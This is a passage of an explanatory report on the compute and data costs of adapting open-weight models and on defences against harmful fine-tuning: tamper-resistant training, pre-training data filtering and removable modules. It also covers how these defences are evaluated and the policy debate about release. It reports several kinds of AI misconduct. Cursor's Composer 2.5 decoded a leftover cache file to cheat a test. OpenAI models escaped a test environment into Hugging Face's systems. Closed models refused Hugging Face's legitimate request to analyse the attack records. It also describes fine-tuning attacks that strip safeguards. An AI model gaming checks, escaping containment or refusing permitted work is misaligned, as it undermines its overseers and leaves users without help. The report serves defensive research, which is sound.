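| Supervised fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters, 6 million tokens | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | $1 on a rented chip; $2.64 on Tinker, with LoRA |
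| Reinforcement learning, same model, 512,000 attempts | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | $450 to $1,500 |
| Continued pre-training in Korean (*RedWhale*) | 498 chip-hours | $2,500 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 100,000 chip-hours | Up to $500,000 |
| Cursor's additions to Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2 | About 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Probably tens of millions of dollars |

Apart from the Tinker price, these costs are estimates based on $5 per chip-hour, not amounts that anyone has reported paying.

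### Failed runs, testing and staff

Counting only the final run leaves out the experiments that led to it. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used less than a quarter of the computing time in their study. They first compared design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 hours, because some choices made training unstable beyond that point. They then used 16,000-hour runs to check whether the best choices worked together before starting the longest run. Their purpose was research, and a company that copied the finished recipe could skip much of this work.

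Outsiders can rarely see how much companies spend on experiments. Epoch AI has compared the total computing used for research with the amount used for final training runs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It had to assume that each period's spending paid for models released one quarter later.

The clinic can easily afford failed runs, since twenty attempts at 12 minutes each would cost $20. Twenty attempts at the reinforcement learning example above could cost up to $30,000, so it would be worth testing settings on shorter runs first.

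Testing during training also takes compute. Every 100 updates, Khatri and colleagues tested the model with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 unseen problems, or 16,000 attempts in total. In their standard set-up, the model made 76,800 training attempts over the same 100 updates. Test attempts need only the forward pass, so they add about 5% to the FLOP.

Building a good test takes more effort than running it. Cursor built its test from its engineers' real programming sessions and has replaced it several times as the work changed. It also had to watch for cheating, and used AI monitoring tools to find and diagnose cases. In one task, Composer 2.5 decoded a leftover cache file to find the signature of a deleted function, which lists the function's inputs.

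None of the bills above includes salaries. Suppose an employee who costs the clinic $50 an hour spends three eight-hour days preparing the data, setting up the software and reading the model's mistakes. That comes to $1,200, which would pay for 1,200 of the 12-minute training runs. It doesn't include the time staff spent labelling the letters.

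## Making released models costlier to adapt to harmful tasks

Anyone who downloads a model can adapt it with as little data and compute as the clinic needs, including people who want it for surveillance, fraud or weapons. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do neither once the weights are public, and licences deter only people who respect them. Henderson and colleagues therefore proposed "task blocking", which aims to produce weights that still take little data and compute to adapt to useful tasks, but take as much to adapt to a chosen harmful task as random weights would.

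### Self-destructing models

Henderson and colleagues call a model with this property self-destructing. Their training method needs labelled data for one useful task and one harmful task, and it repeats these steps:

1. The inner loop imitates someone adapting the model. It copies the current weights, adds an output layer for the harmful task and trains the copy on harmful examples for a set number of steps.
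2. After each step, the program measures the copy's loss on other examples of the harmful task.
3. The outer loop returns to the original weights and adjusts them so that the copy would have had a higher loss throughout, while the loss on the useful task falls.
4. The program also improves the imitation adapter's output layer and learning rate, so that the weights face a stronger opponent in the next round.

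The outer loop therefore tries to minimise this quantity:

Useful-task loss − average harmful-task loss over the inner steps

Without the first term, the method could succeed by wrecking the whole network. The second term has a loophole on yes-or-no tasks, because a model that always gives the wrong answer has a very high loss but still reveals the right one. To close it, the program applies the best simple correction to the copy's outputs before measuring the loss. The correction improved blocking only slightly.

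The test used BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4.4 million parameters, around 1/1,800 as many as the clinic's model. The useful task was to identify people's professions from short biographies, and the "harmful" task was to identify their gender. Gender stood in for traits that a government might use to pick out a persecuted group. After fine-tuning, the blocked model identified gender no better than a network with random weights, whatever the number of training examples. Sixteen inner steps were enough, even though the researchers tried to adapt the model for up to 1,000 steps. An older method that removes information about gender from the model, with no inner loop to account for later training, made no difference once fine-tuning began.

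The experiment covered one tiny model, one dataset and one pair of tasks. The blocked model stayed good at identifying professions, but it had trained on exactly that task. Henderson and colleagues didn't test whether people could still adapt it to other useful tasks with little data or compute, and such adaptation is the main reason to release weights. They measured how much data adaptation required and left compute to later work. The method also requires a developer to foresee the harmful task and collect data for it.

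### Tamper-resistant training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to Llama 3 8B. Tampering here means changing a model's weights to remove a safeguard. The paper's method, TAR, first adds an ordinary safeguard and then trains the model against simulated attacks, each a short fine-tuning run. Calculating exactly how a change to the starting weights would affect the result of such a run is impractical for a model this large, so TAR treats the changes made by the attack as fixed and applies the final gradient directly to the starting weights.

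Tamirisa and colleagues also changed the outer loop's objective. When they tried to raise the attacker's loss, as Henderson and colleagues had done, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell back. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text after an attack worked better, and eventually worked throughout each simulated attack. Another term in the training objective keeps the model's internal calculations on harmless text close to what they were before.

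They then tried up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack and averaged the results. The hazardous subjects were represented by multiple-choice questions on related expert knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%:

| Subject | No defence | Four other defences, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge without defence | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% to 66.0% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
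| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% to 47.5% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% to 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR kept the scores much lower than the other defences, but general knowledge fell by an average of 10.6 points, a loss legitimate users would notice. It was also less effective at protecting refusals. After attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

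Other researchers have found such defences weaker than their developers reported. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two independent evaluations in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) found that these defences are very hard to test and that the results can easily make them look more durable than they are. The paper advises researchers to limit their claims to precisely defined attackers.

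In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) still found a gap between developers' claims about their defences and other teams' test results. They report that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best result in other teams' tests is only several hundred fine-tuning steps. These figures may be closer than they look, because one step can process many examples. However, they also report that defences which survive repeated fine-tuning tend to seriously harm the model's general knowledge and fluency.

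### Hidden abilities and missing ones

Refusal training can be undone with little data, as one would expect if it only hides an ability that adapting the model can elicit. Unlearning is meant to go further by training a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. That is far too few to teach a whole scientific field, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

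To force anyone adapting a model to teach it a restricted subject, a developer has to make sure that the model doesn't learn the subject before release. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by fine-tuning each defended model on the same small sample of text from the subject and measuring its loss. They then find the point in an ordinary model's training at which it had the same loss. A result of 0.6 means that the defended model predicts the subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. If fine-tuning on a small sample brings this figure close to 1, the ability was only hidden.

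### Filtering the pre-training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning a subject is to remove that subject from its pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They pre-trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with the full data and some with filtered data. The filter's first stage keeps any document with fewer than two terms from a technical word list, which is more than 90% of documents. In the second stage, a small language model selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every document with two or more of the terms, or about 8% of the pre-training documents.

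The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject, so people could adapt them to harmless tasks without accidentally weakening the defence. Defences added after training held up less well under such fine-tuning.

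These models were weak by current standards, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about related knowledge rather than actual attempts to cause harm. The attack was also small in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. By the six-FLOP rule, training on 300 million tokens takes about nine hours and costs about $45 on the example chip used for the clinic. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in compute if the attacker already has suitable data.

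That assumption may matter more than the price of chips. The datasets and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used as a harmless stand-in cost more than $200,000 to make, and text on real hazards could be harder to obtain. If so, filtering would work mainly by forcing attackers to find data, which is often the expensive part of legitimate adaptation too. Nobody yet knows how much effort it would take to build a dataset on real hazards, or how well a model would learn from it.

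In some fields, the data are easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences, most of which are public. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Further training on viral proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The compute for this cost less than $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

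### Filtering words, adding suppression and removing modules

Filtering out whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and misses hazardous sentences in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. A small classifier used context to mark medical words and phrases. The training program replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder and didn't train the model to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

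The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These ratios measure medical performance before retraining, rather than the amount of data needed to restore it. Restoring it took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

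Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add active suppression to filtering. They remove the most medical documents, which make up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step on some of the removed documents in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting them. The table gives the number of medical tokens, in millions, needed to bring each model to the loss of an unfiltered model of the same size:

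| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression increased the data required about 20-fold. It had little effect on general text but increased the loss on biology questions somewhat more than filtering alone did. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and heavier token filtering at this size, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

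With filtering, a developer that wants to offer several versions of a model must train each one separately. Roland and colleagues avoid this by giving each restricted subject its own small module inside the network. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Deleting a module leaves a model much like one trained on filtered data, with about the same resistance to fine-tuning. In their main comparison, one training run replaced five. A developer could publish the weights without the module and host the complete model for approved users. The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The team expects an attacker with much more data to recover some of the missing ability, as with filtering.

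It is less clear whether these defences get stronger as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pre-training compute. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of tokens needed rose with size, but they trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, the number of tokens needed after document filtering hardly changes with model size, but each token takes more compute in a larger model, so the compute needed rises about sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest. Nobody has tested any of this on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

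### What filtering cannot stop

A model that wasn't trained on a subject can still use information about it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the same kind of question they had been unable to answer without it. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues are less reassured, because experts search their own field better than beginners do, and a model trained on the subject may likewise search better than one that wasn't. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

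O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a form of training after pre-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It made models worse at using hazardous passages in the prompt, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood every attack they tried. Teaching models false information about the subject didn't clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores.

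Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data. It works less well for general tendencies, such as producing insults or agreeing to harmful requests, which require no special facts. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate than models trained with it. Casper and colleagues also cite poor results for narrow scientific topics and for one use of filtering on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Roland and colleagues' experiments with children's stories suggest why narrow topics are difficult. A model trained without stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through training, presumably because it had learned most of what it needed from other stories. Offensive hacking may also be hard to filter out, since it has so much in common with defending computers and with ordinary programming.

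### How to score a defence

Filtering documents from the training data withstood about 300 million tokens of further training in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments and 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's. Both teams used much the same defence, but O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models could answer questions on the subject, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well they predicted medical text. A model can improve at that partly by picking up the field's vocabulary and style. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller, which made the unfiltered model's performance easier to match.

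A useful score would therefore be the extra data and compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance on the harmful task, compared with an undefended model. It should be reported in absolute amounts as well as ratios. With suppression, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model took 20 times as much training to adapt as with filtering alone, but training it on 2.09 million tokens would still take only about half a minute on the example chip. The test of performance must also be sound. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard questions about hazardous biology, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

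The score also has to cover many ways of adapting the model, and it should be based on the one that succeeds with the least data and compute. Tamirisa and colleagues averaged over their attacks, but a real attacker would use the best result. Henderson and colleagues' formulas take the best result from a set of methods, and Glarou and Jaggi report the learning rate and schedule that needed the fewest tokens for each model. Even so, a test can show only that a defence survived the attacks in it. If one attacker succeeds and shares the modified model, others can download it instead of fine-tuning their own. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

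A score for resistance should also count side effects, since replacing a model's weights with noise would make it perfectly resistant but useless. The abilities closest to the blocked subject usually suffer most. If the clinic had downloaded a model with medicine filtered out of its training data, it would have been among the legitimate users who lost the most. Filtering can also affect how a model responds to later training. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others, the token-filtered model learned the difference well, while the document-filtered one refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

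Researchers mostly measure a defence's side effects before anyone adapts the defended model. For the clinic, the more relevant test would be to fine-tune the defended and undefended models on the same labelled letters and compare their data efficiency curves. There is no standard test for this or for resistance to harmful adaptation. Casper and colleagues found that different teams measure resistance in tokens, steps, compute or effort, and that no benchmark covers the full range of ways to tamper with a model. They also found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests.

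## What cheap adaptation implies for releasing weights

If a developer publishes a capable model's weights and can't reliably block harmful fine-tuning, someone will probably adapt the model to a harmful task eventually. Adaptation costs little money and keeps getting cheaper, and the developer can't take the weights back. This is the usual argument against publishing, but the decision also depends on what the person misusing the model could have done without the release, and on what everyone else would lose if the weights stayed private.

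### Every model within reach

Publishing a model also makes available every model that people can produce from it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore advise judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced person could get out of it through fine-tuning. In notation like Henderson and colleagues', the quantity to estimate is:

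Reachable harm at budget *B* = max *M*(*f*(θ)), over all methods *f* that cost at most *B*

Here θ is the released weights and *M* is performance on the harmful task. Testing how often the released model refuses harmful requests covers only the case of zero adaptation data and compute, and can be very misleading. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the experts' score of about 20%.

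The choice of budget depends on who might adapt the model, and Tse and colleagues distinguish four such groups. The last column below applies the rental price of $5 per chip-hour to jobs like those described earlier.

| Group | What they can do | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run published models, jailbreaks and other people's modified versions | A download |
| Skilled developers | Use LoRA and public editing tools on one machine | $1 for the clinic's run, or $40 an hour for eight chips, which can just hold Kimi K2.5's weights in 4-bit form |
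| Professional teams | Fine-tune all the weights and build agents around the model | Over $1,000 an hour for the 208 chips that Kimi K2.5 needs |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data and compute comparable to a developer's | Tens of millions of dollars, judging by Cursor's Composer 2 |

Tse and colleagues expect the largest open-weight models to mainly help well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and skill. The compute costs $40 an hour, so skill is probably the greater obstacle. But ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has modified, so a developer should plan for the largest budget among those willing to share their modified models, rather than for what a typical user can afford.

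A developer can withdraw a closed model from all its users, but once it has released a model's weights, it can only stop further downloads, not recall the copies people already have. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all its customers. Because downloaded weights can't be withdrawn like this, a mistaken release is more serious, though no more likely, which is a reason to test thoroughly before release. The same permanence is a reason for the clinic to prefer open weights, since nobody else can switch off the model that sorts its letters.

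The cost of adapting a model falls after its release as chips get cheaper, methods improve and newer models generate better training examples. A developer that tests its model against a $10,000 attack also accepts the risk of the stronger attack that $10,000 will buy in three years. However, attackers will have less and less reason to choose the old model as newer ones become available, and Couch's tests show how quickly small models improve.

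### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow its marginal risk. They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
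3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that six were incomplete. Those six hadn't shown that open models made misuse worse, though their conclusions weren't necessarily wrong.

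They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models as well. Their assessment of sexual images of real people made without consent was very different. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no expertise could then use the result. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop. Much of the added harm came from how easily people could adapt the models.

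The verdict on software flaws now looks out of date, because it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that AI wouldn't shift the balance towards attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an early poll of experts suggesting that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term, and notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from public release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so an ability that one company withholds could be available for download within a year.

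Marginal risk also has a weakness when many developers release models in turn. Suppose each may release any model that scores up to 3 points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. After ten releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher, even though every release followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both warn that small increases can add up. A developer can guard against this by setting a fixed limit as well as a relative one.

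Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model's weights. It doesn't cover how benefits compare with risks or what would be lost by withholding the weights, and it can't be used to assess threats that nobody has thought of.

### One task from three starting points

Suppose a gang wants a model that writes convincing messages posing as the clinic, to trick patients into paying false bills. The gang needs examples of good messages, which cost $5 each. The numbers of examples here are invented, but the compute costs follow the earlier estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model.

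| Starting point | Examples | Cost of examples | Cost of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New open-weight model | 400 | $2,000 | About $1 |
| Older open-weight model | 2,000 | $10,000 | A few dollars |
| Random weights | At least 2,000 | At least $10,000 | $2.5 million |

The new model saves the gang about $2.5 million compared with training one from random weights. But the gang could have used the older model, so the new release saves it only $8,000. If a freelance writer would do the same work for $1,500, the release saves nothing.

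The effect of those $8,000 depends on what the gang expects to steal. If it expects $50,000, it would have gone ahead with the older model. If it expects $1,000, neither model is worth the expense. The release changes the decision only for gangs that expect between $2,000 and $10,000, so its effect depends on how many gangs are in that range. (A gang that would have gone ahead anyway might also spend the savings on versions in more languages.)

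The answer can change completely with the required quality. If the older model can't write messages this convincing, however many examples it is given, the alternatives are hiring a human writer or spending $2.5 million on training. A developer would therefore learn more from comparing costs at several levels of performance than from a single figure.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest making this kind of comparison in bits. If a model's weights hardly reduce the complexity of an unsafe task, they argue, releasing them does not make the task easier. This compares the model with having no model at all, like the $2.5 million figure above. To match marginal risk, the comparison would have to assume that the attacker already has an older model:

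Marginal information = *C*(*T*, δ | θ_old) − *C*(*T*, δ | θ_old, θ_new)

Here *C* is the length of the shortest program that performs task *T* at level δ with the models listed after the bar. This version does not require estimating complexity without any model. But researchers have only upper bounds for both terms, so the difference they calculate may be too high or too low. A difference in bits is also a poor guide to the difference in financial cost.

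### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect suitable data and can spend millions of dollars on compute, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models as such an attacker might.

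One comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, that level means giving beginners real help in creating known biological threats. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should also be below that level. In OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 on one by a single point and did worse on the rest. In four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two performed about equally on average.

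The other comparison was with open-weight models already available. The fine-tuned model was generally the most capable, but usually not by much. It roughly matched Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and did slightly better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On a new set of troubleshooting questions, it did clearly better than all the open models. In the SecureBio tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing.

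Fine-tuning added little in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. In simulated networks, none of the models completed any task without hints. Most failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology without substantially advancing it. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They add that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach the "High" level.

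One flaw in the test exaggerates the marginal risk: the team fine-tuned only its own model, so it underestimated what people could get out of the others. Other flaws understate the risk. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. The biology comparison also used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. This is a fair way to compare abilities, but using it to measure marginal risk assumes that attackers can already get past all of o3's safeguards.

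Zhang finds the same results more worrying. On the test of practical knowledge, the best open and closed models came within five points of human experts. A small difference between models is less reassuring if all of them are close to experts. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

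OpenAI's exercise seems to have remained unusual, since Casper and colleagues found few tampering tests. Z.AI came closer to it with GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners evaluated the model first, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They don't say whether anyone fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, a test they recommend before any frontier open-weight release.

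### What attackers may be short of

Being able to adapt a model with little data and compute matters less if adaptation isn't an attacker's main obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They also suggest that information may not be the main barrier. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

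Those studies tested models much weaker than today's. In February 2026, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A model that can troubleshoot a failed experiment provides some practical skill that a text search can't.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. Cheaper fine-tuning directly reduces the need for only some of these. A fraud gang that already has bank accounts and a list of patients may need only a $2,000 model that writes good messages. A group that wants to make a biological weapon but has no laboratory gains much less.

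Good training data can also be hard to get. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a beginner has. As with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, the data may cost far more than the compute, at least until one capable group publishes its result.

### Who else needs cheap adaptation

For most users, the low cost of adaptation is the reason to want open weights. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A supplier that had to recover millions of dollars would probably not serve either group. The clinic is in a similar position because its data is confidential and no vendor has reason to learn its filing system.

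Researchers also need weights because many studies of how models work require access to their internal calculations, and because they can't repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer has retired it. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that openness lets more people decide what counts as acceptable behaviour from a model. But they acknowledge that some research needs the training data too, and that developers of open models don't get the user feedback that helps companies improve closed ones.

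Defenders can also benefit from open weights. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines. The attack also shows how much damage a capable model can do, so both sides of the debate can cite it.

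Practical obstacles and risks can limit these benefits. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge with open models, and 18% named difficulty with fine-tuning or customising them. Fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless datasets had this effect. Weaker safeguards would hardly matter for a model that only outputs a folder name, but a clinic that fine-tuned a chatbot for patients would have to test its safeguards again.

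Defences that raise the cost of every kind of adaptation would therefore hurt these users first. A Māori broadcaster may have to give up on adapting a model if the cost rises, while a fraud gang can cover the increase with money taken from its victims. This is why Henderson and colleagues wanted to raise the cost of adaptation only for harmful tasks.

### Between open and closed

A developer can offer hosted fine-tuning as a middle option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. This keeps the provider in control, but it doesn't suit the clinic's confidential data. It also isn't completely safe, since researchers have used such services to remove closed models' safeguards.

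Staged release gives selected testers access first, then paying customers, and finally the public. The delay gives defenders time to fix software flaws that the model can find, for example, but it doesn't change what attackers can do with the weights once they are public. A developer can also restrict downloads to approved users, but any of them can pass on a copy. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce. Roland and colleagues' removable modules are another compromise.

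Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model if the risk stays acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. It should stage or restrict the release of a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone model. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the closed frontier, and much lighter measures for models well below it. But the frontier moves, so a model that would have needed intensive testing in January could qualify for lighter measures in December, even though it is no less dangerous. The zones help because their limits don't depend on what closed models can do.

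Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tying openness to demonstrated safety. They point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. But if Krueger is right, no test can demonstrate safety, and a strict reading of their standard would rule out releasing any capable model. To be workable, the standard has to specify how much evidence is enough.

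Matching tests to particular attackers would make the evidence easier to judge. Zhang wants developers to write down their assumptions about attackers before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. A developer could then report the best harmful performance it reached with $100, $10,000 and $1 million, as Je and Raffel plot accuracy against the number of labels. A single worst-case score doesn't show whether danger starts at $100 or $1 million, which matters because far more people can spend $100.

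### How the law counts adaptation compute

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and the duties then cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose fines for breaching them.

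California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. These developers must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required this kind of transparency and left technical measures to developers.

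Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below both thresholds. The first two rows below assume an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the other rows use Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's stated shares of compute.

| Job | Compute added | Compared with the EU's one-third threshold | Compared with California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's supervised run | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1/800,000 | 1/340 million |
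| Reinforcement learning with 512,000 attempts | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1/1,800 | 1/770,000 |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 times | About a sixth |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 17 times | About a third |

The clinic avoids a lot of paperwork under these thresholds, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. A company that gave someone else's model as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero received, using 3.75% of the pre-training compute, would reach only about a ninth of the EU threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute. Even an attacker who spent $1 million on Kimi K2.5 would get about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP at the earlier prices, roughly a seventh of the threshold. Neither law does much to prevent harmful adaptation by outsiders, because criminals wouldn't file the documentation even if they exceeded the thresholds.

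Duties on the original developer can be more effective because they apply before the weights are public. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice recommends the same core safety measures for open and closed models. It emphasises safeguards before release for open models, because developers can't easily monitor their use afterwards.

### The 2026 debate in the United States

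In July 2024, a US Commerce Department report found no need yet to restrict open models, according to PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024). The question returned in 2026 as Chinese open-weight models improved and spread. In August, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies built seven of them.

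On 24 July, a group of technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software behind much of the internet. Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. The letter, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It also defends distillation, which US officials had accused Chinese companies of using to copy American models. Distillation directly affects the cost of adaptation because it is one of the cheapest ways to get training examples.

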